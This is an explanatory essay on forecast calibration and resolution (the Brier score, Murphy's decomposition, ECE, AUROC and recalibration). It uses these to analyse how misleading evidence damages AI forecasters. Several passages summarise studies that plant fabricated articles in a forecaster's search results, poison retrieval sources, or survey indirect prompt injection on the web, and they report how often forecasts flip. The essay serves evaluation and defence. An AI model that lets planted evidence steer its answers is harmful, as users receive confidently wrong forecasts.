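# Resolution and Calibration of Model Confidence Under Misleading Evidence

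## Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration and resolution are two properties of probability forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster has good resolution if events given high probabilities happen at a clearly different rate from events given low ones. Meteorologists developed both ideas to grade forecasts of rain, and researchers now apply them to AI systems, which can attach a probability to a prediction or an answer. The two properties can fail separately, and a correction that fixes poor calibration does not improve poor resolution. This matters when a system's input contains misleading evidence, meaning text that points towards a false conclusion.

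A constant forecaster and an exaggerating forecaster answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out yes. The constant forecaster states 50% every time. Its calibration is perfect, since half the events happen, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which events to prepare for. The exaggerating forecaster sorts the questions into two piles of 50, and states 95% for everything in one pile and 5% for everything in the other. In the 95% pile 40 events happen, and in the 5% pile 10 do, so anyone who acted on the piles would do much better than chance. But the forecasts are too extreme, and should have been 80% and 20%.

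Real forecasters exaggerate in this way too. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Rain was more frequent after the higher forecasts, but the highest forecasts were far too high. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20% and only half of those of 80% or more.

### The Brier score

Brier's paper proposed a single grade that reflects both faults. Code each outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, call the stated probability p, and average the squared differences over all N questions:

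Brier score = (1/N) Σ (y − p)²

A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A forecaster who states 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles every figure, so some papers use a scale from 0 to 2.

Brier squared the error so that forecasters would have no incentive to report something other than what they believed. Suppose an event has a true chance c and the forecaster states p. The average penalty is c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p², which rearranges to (p − c)² + c(1 − c). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero exactly when p equals c. Prati and Johari (2026) prove this in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* and contrast it with the absolute error |y − p|. Under absolute error, the best report is 0 or 1 whenever the true chance is not exactly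 one half, so the exaggerating forecaster would score better by exaggerating further.

The constant forecaster is penalized 0.25 on each of the 100 questions, so its Brier score is 0.25. The exaggerating forecaster is penalized 0.0025 on 80 questions and 0.9025 on the other 20, for an average of 0.1825. The exaggerating forecaster scores better, but a reader can't tell from the two scores what each forecaster did wrong.

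### Murphy's identity

*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the Brier score into three terms, which measure calibration, resolution and the uncertainty of the outcomes. The original proof was long, but a shorter one needs only school algebra.

Put all the questions with the same stated probability into one bin. Bin k holds nₖ questions with stated probability pₖ, and fₖ is the share of them that happened. Write b for the base rate, the share of all N questions that happened. For any question in bin k, split the error in two by way of the bin's frequency:

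y − pₖ = (y − fₖ) + (fₖ − pₖ)

Now square both sides and add up over the bin. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(y − fₖ)(fₖ − pₖ), but it disappears in the sum. The reason is that fₖ is the average of the outcomes in the bin, so the deviations y − fₖ add up to zero, while fₖ − pₖ is the same number for every question there. That leaves

squared errors in bin k = Σ (y − fₖ)² + nₖ(fₖ − pₖ)²

The first part simplifies. In the bin, nₖfₖ events happened and each contributes (1 − fₖ)²; the other nₖ(1 − fₖ) did not, and each contributes fₖ². Together they come to nₖfₖ(1 − fₖ). Adding up all the bins and dividing by N gives

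Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖfₖ(1 − fₖ) + (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − pₖ)²

The second sum already measures miscalibration. For the first, note that the average of fₖ, weighted by bin size, is just b. The weighted average of fₖ² is b² plus the variance of the bin frequencies around b. So the first sum equals b − b² minus that variance, and the whole identity reads

Brier = REL − RES + UNC

REL = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − pₖ)²

RES = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − b)²

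UNC = b(1 − b)

REL, the reliability term, is confusingly named because a high value means poor reliability. Webster, in *Decomposing the Brier score as simple expectations*, suggests that "miscalibration" would have been a better word. RES, the resolution term, has a minus sign because higher resolution lowers the score. UNC, the uncertainty term, is the variance of the outcomes, which is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen.

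If the exaggerating forecaster keeps the same two piles but states 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.95 and 0.05, the stated probabilities match the frequencies. Of the 50 questions at 0.8, 40 happen, and of the 50 at 0.2, 10 happen, so REL is 0. Each frequency lies 0.3 from the base rate of 0.5, so RES is 0.3² = 0.09. UNC is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By the identity, the Brier score is REL − RES + UNC = 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Scoring the questions directly gives the same result, since 80 questions score 0.04 each and 20 score 0.64 each, for a total of 16 over 100 questions.

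Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the terms by comparing the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the issued forecasts, corrected forecasts that replace each stated probability with the observed frequency in its bin, and base-rate forecasts that state the base rate every time. REL is the issued score minus the corrected score, RES is the base-rate score minus the corrected score, and UNC is the base-rate score. For the exaggerating forecaster, the issued score is 0.1825, the corrected score is 0.16 and the base-rate score is 0.25, so REL is 0.0225 and RES is 0.09.

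Siegert also analyses 27 real yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. The issued probabilities had a Brier score of 0.139, compared with 0.116 for the corrected ones and 0.241 for the base rate. REL is therefore about 0.02 and RES is 0.125, so the forecasts separated warmer from cooler summers well, and miscalibration added little to their score.

The Brier score also measures what a constant forecaster loses by giving every case the same probability. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, describe a population in which half the cases have a 90% chance of the outcome and half have a 10% chance. A forecast of 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than that of a forecast that reports the two chances, a loss that no calibration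 check would reveal.

The two terms can also change independently in people. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer, before and after seeing an AI classifier's output. One group saw the classifier's original, rather cautious probabilities and mostly learned to give less extreme probabilities themselves. That group's REL fell from 0.063 to 0.041, but its RES rose by only 0.010, no clear improvement over the groups that saw other versions of the output.

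The identity is exact when all forecasts in a bin have the same value. When they vary, analysts usually use the bin's average forecast as pₖ. The three terms then add up to the score of those averages, which can differ slightly from the score of the original forecasts. The difference was 0.00007 in Siegert's summer series. Small samples also distort the estimates of REL and RES.

### ECE and AUROC

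Papers on language models report two other measures more often than Murphy's terms. Expected calibration error, or ECE, uses the same bins as REL but takes the absolute gap instead of the squared one:

ECE = (1/N) Σ nₖ|fₖ − pₖ|

The exaggerating forecaster misses by 0.15 in both piles, so ECE is 0.15 and REL is 0.15², or 0.0225. ECE is easier to interpret because it is an average miss in probability. But it is not a component of the Brier score, and it treats one large miss the same as many small ones with the same total. If a system misses by 0.05 on every question, its ECE is 0.05 and its REL is 0.0025. If another system is perfectly calibrated on nine tenths of its questions and misses by 0.5 on the rest, its ECE is also 0.05, but its REL is 0.025, ten times as high. Misleading evidence that badly damages a few answers would produce the second pattern, and ECE alone would not distinguish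 it from a small miss on every question.

The constant forecaster gets a perfect score of zero on both ECE and REL. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that measures based on bins can unfairly reward a predictor that gives the average accuracy as its confidence on every input. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same degenerate case, where ECE is zero but ranking is no better than chance, and gives it as a reason to report a ranking measure alongside ECE.

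That ranking measure is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Ties count as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. This convention matters a good deal when a system uses only a few different confidence values.

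For the forecaster who states 0.8 and 0.2, 50 events happened and 50 did not, which makes 2,500 pairs. In 40 × 40 = 1,600 of them, the event that happened has 0.8 and the other has 0.2, which counts as a win. In 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, the forecasts are reversed. The remaining 800 pairs are ties and count as 400 wins, so AUROC is 2,000/2,500, or 0.80.

RES and AUROC both measure discrimination, the ability of a score to separate cases that turn out true from cases that turn out false, but only AUROC depends on whether the higher scores go with the true cases. RES does not, because it squares the distance between each bin's frequency and the base rate. If the forecaster swaps the two labels, stating 0.2 where 40 of 50 events happen and 0.8 where 10 of 50 happen, RES is still 0.09, but AUROC falls to 0.20, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Prati and Johari give the extreme case of a classifier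 that is always certain and always wrong. Its RES equals UNC, the highest value possible, and the failure appears entirely in REL, which is 1.

| Forecaster | States (pile where 40 of 50 happen / pile where 10 of 50 happen) | Brier | REL | RES | UNC | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerating | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.1825 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
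| Calibrated | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reversed | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

So a high RES is good news only if AUROC, or a look at the bins, confirms that the ranking runs the right way.

Unlike AUROC, RES also depends on the base rate. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 questions come out yes, and a forecaster still puts 80% of the yes cases and 20% of the no cases in the upper pile. AUROC stays at 0.80, but RES drops from 0.09 to about 0.015, because when yes is rare even the upper pile is mostly no, and neither pile's frequency is far from the base rate.

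### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a corrected one, using a rule fitted to past outcomes. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) compares two common rules. Temperature scaling converts the probability to log-odds, divides by a single number T, and converts back; a T above 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which can take almost any rising shape but is less stable when fitted to few outcomes.

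For the exaggerating forecaster, a temperature of about 2.12 turns 0.95 into 0.8 and 0.05 into 0.2. This lowers REL from 0.0225 to zero and the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16. AUROC stays at 0.80 because it depends only on the ranking of the forecasts, which a strictly increasing rule preserves. RES also stays the same, provided the bins are the groups of equal forecasts, because the rule changes each group's forecast without moving any question between groups. Zhu and Ebert, writing on weather forecasts, make the general point that statistical correction can always restore reliability but cannot improve resolution.

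Two qualifications apply. First, isotonic regression has flat steps, which turn some pairs into ties and can shift AUROC slightly. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that a non-decreasing correction preserves AUROC only up to the handling of ties. Second, an increasing rule can bring REL to zero only if the frequencies rise with the stated probabilities. For the reversed forecaster they fall, so the best an increasing rule can do is squeeze the stated probabilities towards 50%. The useful correction is to swap the two numbers, which is a decreasing rule and changes the ranking.

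*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports temperatures mostly between 5 and 10 for the scaling methods it tested on language models. Temperatures this high lower confidence on every question and bring it near the model's average accuracy. The resulting ECE was competitive with that of the paper's own training method, but the AUROC remained unsatisfactory, which a developer looking only at ECE would have missed.

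### Forecasting events and rating one's own answers

UNC has been constant so far, but it can differ between sets of outcomes, which affects comparisons of Brier scores. In Webster's example of a fair coin, the forecasts "50% for heads" and "25% for two heads in a row" are both perfect, yet their expected scores are 0.25 and 0.1875 because the rarer event has less variance. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that scores from tournaments whose events happened at different rates cannot be compared fairly.

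The mistake is easy to make with real figures. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) forecasts whether a new word will appear in a given community's records in a given year. In one experiment the word appeared in 90.2% of cases and the Brier score was 0.067, which is less impressive than it looks because forecasting 90.2% every time would score 0.088. In a second experiment, with a lower base rate, the score rose to 0.115. REL was negligible in both experiments and hardly changed between them. Comparing the raw scores therefore overstated the damage to calibration and, according to the paper, understated the loss of information.

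For AI systems the danger depends on what the probability is about. Suppose a model forecasts whether a central bank will raise interest rates in March, once without and once with a fabricated article in its input. Call these the clean run and the attacked run. The article may change the forecast, but it does not change what the bank does (leaving aside articles that move markets). Both runs face the same outcomes, so UNC is identical and cancels:

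change in Brier = change in REL − change in RES

UNC is the score of a judge who always states the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018) also rely on this fact when they compare human forecasters in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Forecasters who answer the same questions can then be compared question by question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models on prediction markets, where people trade on future events, by taking the difference in squared error on each market that both models forecast. This pairing removes the noise caused by differences in question difficulty.

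Now suppose the model answers a factual question and we measure its confidence. The confidence signal could be a stated percentage, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, or the agreement among repeated answers. The "event" is now that the answer is correct, and the base rate is the model's accuracy. A misleading passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which changes the outcome as well as the forecast, so UNC no longer cancels.

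Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, isolate the effect with a model that states the same confidence q on every answer and has accuracy a. Its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). Suppose q stays at 0.9 while misleading passages cut accuracy from 80% to 50%. The Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.41, with REL accounting for 0.15 of the increase and UNC for 0.09. The Brier score can also improve when accuracy falls. If a model always states its true accuracy, and the passages reduce that accuracy from 50% to 10%, its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09.

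Accuracy also varies widely between ordinary test sets. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-14B for its confidence on several sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA, the model was right 73% of the time and its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the roughly 0.198 it would have got by always stating 73%. On the much harder SimpleQA, it was right 6.6% of the time and scored 0.532, whereas always stating 6.6% would have scored about 0.06. The raw scores correctly rank the SimpleQA result as worse, but they understate the gap, because the low accuracy on SimpleQA made a good Brier score very easy to get.

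Yang and colleagues found the same confusion across pairs of models. The larger the gap in accuracy, the larger the apparent gap in ECE, with a correlation of −0.67, and models that looked better calibrated often lost their lead once accuracy was held equal. Two of their remedies could also be used to compare clean and attacked runs. One keeps only the questions on which both sides were right or both were wrong. The other reweights right and wrong answers so that both sides have the same accuracy. The first remedy discards every question on which the misleading passage turned a right answer into a wrong one, while reweighting keeps them. Those are the questions where it matters most whether the model's confidence fell.

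AUROC avoids part of the problem because it does not depend on the proportion of right to wrong answers, but it is still not fully comparable across the two runs. The answers that the passage flipped move from the correct group to the incorrect one. If the model is highly confident in them, AUROC falls even if the model's confidence in every other answer is unchanged.

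## A constructed case: how one attack can damage either component

The calibrated forecaster from the previous section states 80% for 50 questions, of which 40 turn out yes, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 do. Suppose an attacker puts misleading evidence into its input. The evidence can change the forecasts but not the events they predict, so UNC stays at 0.25 and any rise in the Brier score comes from REL, RES or both, depending on how the forecasts move. The results in this example are calculated from constructed numbers and are not published findings.

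### Exaggerating, reversing and scrambling the forecasts

The mildest attack makes the evidence look more decisive than it is and turns the calibrated forecaster into the exaggerating one. REL rises to 0.0225 and the Brier score to 0.1825, but RES stays at 0.09 and AUROC at 0.80, so recalibration can undo all the damage.

A stronger attack persuades the forecaster of the opposite on every question, making it the reversed forecaster. REL is then 0.36 and the Brier score is 0.52, more than twice the score of a constant 50% forecast, but RES is still 0.09.

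In Murphy's terms this is pure miscalibration, but AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.20, which shows reversed discrimination. The attacked forecasts still contain all the original information, and anyone who knew about the attack could swap the two forecast values and get the score of 0.16 back. The online guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, similarly defines resolution so that wrong forecasts can have it if they separate one type of outcome from another. A user who does not know about the attack gets no benefit from the information in the forecasts and prepares for the wrong events.

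A variant of the decomposition gives a result between the two. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, compare issued, corrected and base-rate forecasts as Siegert does, but they require that the corrected probability never decrease as the stated probability rises. For the fully reversed forecaster, the best such correction is 50% on every question, which scores 0.25. The miscalibration term is then 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27 and the resolution term is zero, so a quarter of the added loss of 0.36 counts as lost resolution. Dimitriadis and colleagues justify the restriction by noting that practitioners routinely dismiss decreasing estimates as artifacts. Dismissing them is reasonable for rain forecasts, but a decreasing pattern may be real under an attack.

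The third attack reverses a random half of the forecasts, 25 from each pile. The 80% pile then contains 25 untouched questions, of which 20 happen, and 25 reversed ones, of which 5 happen. Half of its 50 questions therefore happen, and the same is true of the 20% pile. RES is zero, AUROC is 0.50, REL is 0.3² = 0.09 and the Brier score is 0.34. Recalibration replaces every forecast with 50%, which lowers the Brier score to 0.25. Unlike after a full reversal, no rule based on the stated numbers can do better, because half the questions happen whether the stated forecast is 80% or 20%.

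### Reversing any share of the forecasts

The full reversal and the scrambling attack are two points on one scale. Let s be the share of forecasts that the attack reverses, and suppose the reversed questions are a representative sample of each pile. In the 80% pile, a share 1 − s of the questions still has an 80% chance and a share s has a 20% chance. The frequency in that pile is therefore

0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.8 − 0.6s

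and in the 20% pile it is 0.2 + 0.6s. Each pile misses its stated probability by 0.6s and lies 0.3 − 0.6s from the base rate. Squaring these distances gives the two terms, and the identity gives the score:

REL = 0.36s²

RES = 0.09(1 − 2s)²

Brier = 0.25 + 0.36s² − 0.09(1 − 2s)² = 0.16 + 0.36s

ECE is the unsquared gap between forecast and observed frequency, which is 0.6s. The 80% pile contains a share 0.8 − 0.6s of the yes cases and 0.2 + 0.6s of the no cases. With only two forecast values, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between those shares, or 0.8 − 0.6s. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved a similar linear rule for random errors in the outcome labels, and their formula gives the same result with this case's numbers.

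The attack adds 0.36s to the Brier score. A fraction s of this increase, or 0.36s², is miscalibration, and the remaining 0.36s(1 − s) is lost resolution.

| Share reversed | Brier | REL | RES | ECE | AUROC | Miscalibration's share of the added loss | Brier after the best non-decreasing correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.80 | – | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.178 | 0.0009 | 0.0729 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 5% | 0.1771 |
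| 10% | 0.196 | 0.0036 | 0.0576 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 10% | 0.1924 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.448 | 0.2304 | 0.0324 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.25 |

The Brier score rises in a straight line because each reversed question adds 0.36 on average, regardless of what happens to the others. The split of that increase between the terms depends on all the questions, because REL compares the stated probability with the average outcome in the whole pile, which a few reversed questions barely change.

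At s = 0.1, five questions in each pile are reversed. Of the 50 questions at 80%, 37 happen, and of the 50 at 20%, 13 happen. A developer who sees these results would correct 80% to 74% and 20% to 26%, which lowers the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.1924. This recalibration removes only 0.0036 of the 0.036 that the attack added to the score, and the other 90% is lost resolution.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado explain that recalibration misses the grouping term, their name for the loss from giving one score to cases with different true chances. For the Brier score, this term equals the average variance of the true chance among cases that share a score. In the 80% pile, a share s of the questions has a 20% chance and the rest have an 80% chance, so the variance is 0.36s(1 − s), which equals the resolution the attack destroyed. A recalibration rule uses only the stated number, so it has to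 treat the reversed and untouched questions alike. Recovering the loss would take more information, such as the output of a detector that flags the fabricated article.

A developer who ranked the attacks by ECE would misjudge their severity. The exaggeration attack produces an ECE of 0.15, while reversing a tenth of the forecasts produces only 0.06. But the reversal raises the Brier score more, by 0.036 compared with 0.0225 for exaggeration. Recalibration removes all of the damage from exaggeration but leaves 0.0324 of the increase from the reversal.

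### Attacking every question and attacking a few

Security benchmarks often attack every question because that gives the most data on the attack's effects, but most inputs in deployment may be clean. If the attack always works, s = 1 on the benchmark and all of the added loss is miscalibration. If the same attack reaches only 5% of questions in deployment, s = 0.05 and 95% of the added loss is lost resolution. The model is equally vulnerable in both settings, and the results differ only because the share of attacked questions does.

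Using the benchmark to design a fix could make the forecasts worse. If a developer swapped 80% and 20% in a deployment where 10% of the forecasts were reversed, the swap would correct those but reverse the other 90%, raising the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.484.

The formula depends on the share of forecasts reversed, which can be well below the share attacked. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, planted one fabricated article for each of 500 forecasting questions, and 56% of the forecasts that opposed the article crossed to its side of 50%. The share falls further when the forecaster has to find the article itself. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested a forecaster that searches a news archive once per question. When they placed a fabricated article directly in its input, 80% of the opposing forecasts on stock questions reversed. When the forecaster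 had to search for the article, it found it in 17% of runs, and 33% of opposing forecasts reversed, some presumably because of ordinary variation between runs. If all these reversals were complete and fell at random, miscalibration would account for 80% of the added loss when the article was placed in the input, but only 33% when the forecaster had to search for it.

Nobody has good figures for how often deployed systems meet misleading evidence. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) assumes, without measuring, that between 0.01% and 5% of the transactions on an AI platform are adversarial. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed instructions to AI systems on about 11,700 pages, roughly one in 100,000. Those pages contained commands, not false evidence, and a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording.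 The share of pages is also a poor guide to the share of questions affected, because an attacker can write an article for a single question. The articles that Lu and Zhang planted reached the forecaster's search results 84% of the time.

When attacks are rare, sampling noise can also hide the miscalibration. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, analysts must estimate the Brier components from a finite set of forecasts. In a pile of 50 questions with a true chance of 80%, the observed frequency has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. So an unattacked, perfectly calibrated forecaster with two such piles would show a REL of about 0.0032 by chance, almost as much as the 0.0036 that comes from reversing a tenth of its forecasts. A developer would need many more than 100 questions to distinguish the effect of the attack from chance.

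The standard remedy in weather forecasting is to score unlike cases separately. The CAWCR guide warns that pooling them can mask differences in performance and bias the result towards the most common conditions. If a developer could label the attacked questions, the deployment with s = 0.1 would split into 90 questions with the normal Brier score of 0.16 and 10 with a score of 0.52. The failure in the attacked group would again appear as pure miscalibration, because the label adds the information that the stated probability lacks.

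### What the result assumes

The formulas rest on four assumptions: the forecaster uses two values, the attack targets cases at random, each successful attack completely reverses the forecast, and the attacked cases cannot be identified from the stated confidence.

The split between miscalibration and lost resolution depends more on the balance between high and low forecasts than on how many different values the forecaster uses. Suppose a calibrated forecaster uses many probabilities and states each one as often as its mirror image (30% as often as 70%, for example). Reversing a share s of its forecasts adds 4Vs to the Brier score, where V is the variance of the original forecasts. A fraction s of that increase is still miscalibration, and the remaining 1 − s is lost resolution. These fractions no longer hold when high or low forecasts are rare. Suppose the forecaster states 80% for only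 10 questions and 20% for the other 90, and the attack reverses a tenth of each group. Nine questions from the larger group join the nine that remain at 80%, so half of the 80% forecasts are now reversed ones. The Brier score still rises by 0.036, but 45% of the increase is miscalibration instead of 10%. In general, among questions that have the same forecast after the attack, miscalibration's share of the added loss equals the share of those questions whose forecasts were reversed.

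REL and RES are hard to measure when forecasts take many values. Prati and Johari point out that if every forecast has a different value, each bin contains a single question, so REL equals the whole Brier score and RES equals UNC, however good the forecaster is. Wider bins avoid this, but the result can then depend on how the forecasts are grouped. Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different calibration diagrams for the same set of rain forecasts in Niger when they used 9, 10 and 11 bins.

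An attacker who chooses targets can change both the size of the loss and how it divides between miscalibration and lost resolution. If the attacker only raises forecasts, moving 10 questions from 20% to 80%, the 80% pile grows to 60 questions, of which 42 happen. The total loss is still 0.036, but one sixth of it is miscalibration. An attacker who knows the answers can do more damage with 10 reversals by taking five forecasts from each pile, all of them on the right side of 50%. Each reversal then raises the squared error by 0.60, instead of an average of 0.36, so the Brier score rises to 0.22. Again, one sixth of the increase is miscalibration. This second case is closer to an attack on factual questions, where the attacker can look up the answer and plant a passage that contradicts it.

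Real attacks also move many forecasts only part of the way. Lu and Zhang's single article shifted the average forecast by 0.13, compared with 0.6 for a full reversal here. Suppose the attack moves a tenth of the forecasts from 80% to 40% or from 20% to 60%. The Brier score rises by 0.016. Because only attacked questions have forecasts of 40% or 60%, Murphy's decomposition puts the whole loss in REL and leaves RES at 0.09. A developer could in principle learn that "40%" means 80% and "60%" means 20%, but there are only five questions at each value, and the corrected probability would have to fall as the stated one rises. Under the non-decreasing rule, both values become 50%, and 0.009 of the loss, more than half, counts as lost resolution. If the developer used only two bins, split at 50%, RES would fall to 0.0576, the same as after a full reversal of a tenth of the forecasts.

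The diagnosis therefore depends heavily on whether the model states the same confidence for attacked cases as for clean ones. Published results differ on this. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a model answered questions about building rules and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It gave the top rating to 95% of its answers when its source documents were clean and to 75% when some were poisoned. Of the top-rated answers, 91.4% were correct with clean sources and 61.6% with poisoned ones. In a deployment with both clean and poisoned sources, most attacked answers would have the same rating as most clean ones, and no correction to the rating could separate them.

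The damage can also vary with confidence. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports that, for several models choosing between actions, attacked predictions stayed close to calibrated in some low-confidence bins, but high-confidence predictions were right far less often than their confidence implied. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), the attack raised image classifiers' confidence, so attacked images tended to have higher confidence than clean ones. RES could stay high in that situation because the most confident predictions would fail at a different rate from the rest, while AUROC fell because the errors had moved to the top of the confidence ranking.

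## Human forecasters and the news: the Good Judgment tournament

The attacks in the constructed case moved forecasts by amounts chosen in advance. People who follow real news also revise their forecasts, sometimes too much, and one large tournament recorded how often forecasters made revisions, how large the revisions were, and how accurate the forecasters were. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored several research groups to predict world events. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes how each group built its own platform but worked on the same questions. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, collected probabilities from thousands of volunteers on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012.

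These volunteers read real news, much of it presumably vague or irrelevant, and the organizers planted no false reports. The tournament therefore shows how people handle noisy evidence, but not how they would handle evidence fabricated to mislead them.

### Measuring updates

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, drew on over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. Their main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and changed their forecast on at least ten questions. It uses three measures of how each person updated:

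- Frequency is the number of different forecasts a person made per question, counting the first.
- Size is the average absolute change from one forecast to the next, in percentage points.
- Restating is the share of all forecasts in which the person actively re-entered the old number.

Suppose a forecaster enters 25%, enters 25% again a week later, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. The frequency is three, the restating share is one in four, and the size is 28 points, the average of the 20-point and 36-point changes. The typical participant made two forecasts per question, with an average change of 20 points.

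The project scored forecasts on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and the score for a question was the average of the daily scores from the forecaster's first forecast onwards, so an outdated forecast continued to worsen the score. Because people chose their own questions, Atanasov and colleagues compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

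They also randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured updating on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. Without the split, one badly misjudged question could have produced both a large update and a poor score.

### Small, frequent updates went with accuracy

Of the three measures, update size predicted accuracy best. The correlation between update size on one half of the questions and Brier score on the other half was 0.45, meaning that forecasters who made larger updates tended to have worse scores. For update frequency, the correlation was −0.32, so more frequent updating went with better scores.

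In a regression with all three measures, an untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36. Someone whose updates averaged 10 points would score 0.33, and someone whose updates averaged 31 points would score 0.39. Frequency mattered as much, with predicted scores of 0.33 for people who made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for those who made 1.1. Restating had almost no correlation with accuracy, and it predicted slightly worse scores only when the regression controlled for the other two habits.

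To see which part of the Brier score was responsible, Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters into four groups, splitting them at the median size and the median frequency. All four groups answered the same questions, so UNC is 0.583 for each, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Size and frequency of updates | REL | RES | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.002 | 0.293 | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.014 | 0.224 | 0.374 |
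| Small and infrequent | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.023 | 0.174 | 0.432 |

(UNC is above 0.5, the maximum for yes-or-no questions on this scale, presumably because some questions had three or more possible answers.)

The best group beat the worst on both calibration and resolution, but resolution accounts for 0.119 of the 0.140 gap between their scores, or about 85%. Perfect recalibration would have improved the worst group's score only to 0.409, still worse than any other group's uncorrected score.

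The large updaters mostly had lower resolution, which simple exaggeration would not produce. A forecaster who overstated every piece of news by the same factor would lose calibration but keep all of their resolution, like the exaggerating forecaster. The large updaters may have reacted to news that did not matter, or understood the questions less well before any news arrived.

### Do large updates cause the errors?

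A large update can correct a mistaken forecast, so people should not necessarily make smaller updates. If two people both end at 10%, the one who started at 20% has moved 10 points, while the one who mistakenly started at 60% had to move 50.

The timing of the errors supports this explanation. Small updaters had their greatest advantage on the first forecast, before they had made any updates. If large updates had done the harm, the advantage should have emerged after the updates. A difference of one standard deviation in update size was associated with a difference of 0.12 in the standardized score of the first forecast, but only 0.04 in that of the last. Update frequency was unrelated to the accuracy of first forecasts but strongly related to that of last ones. Frequent updaters also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics, while small updaters scored higher on tests of reasoning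 but did not read more news. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that update frequency reflects how much information people processed, and update size reflects how well they processed it.

Update size also added little information about forecasters whose past accuracy was already known. The coefficient on size fell from 0.098 to 0.024 when the regression included a forecaster's scores on the other half of the questions, as one would expect if small updates are mainly a sign of skill.

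Atanasov and colleagues then used a simulation to test whether update size itself affects accuracy. They multiplied every update by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and rescored each person's last forecast. With a factor of 1.3, the sequence 25%, 45%, 9% becomes 25%, 51%, 4.2%. Shrinking the updates made the last forecasts worse, by up to 4%. Enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved the scores by 0.3%, and even the small updaters would have gained slightly from larger updates. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. These effects are much smaller than the difference between the groups, whose average Brier scores were 0.22 for small updaters and 0.29 for large updaters.

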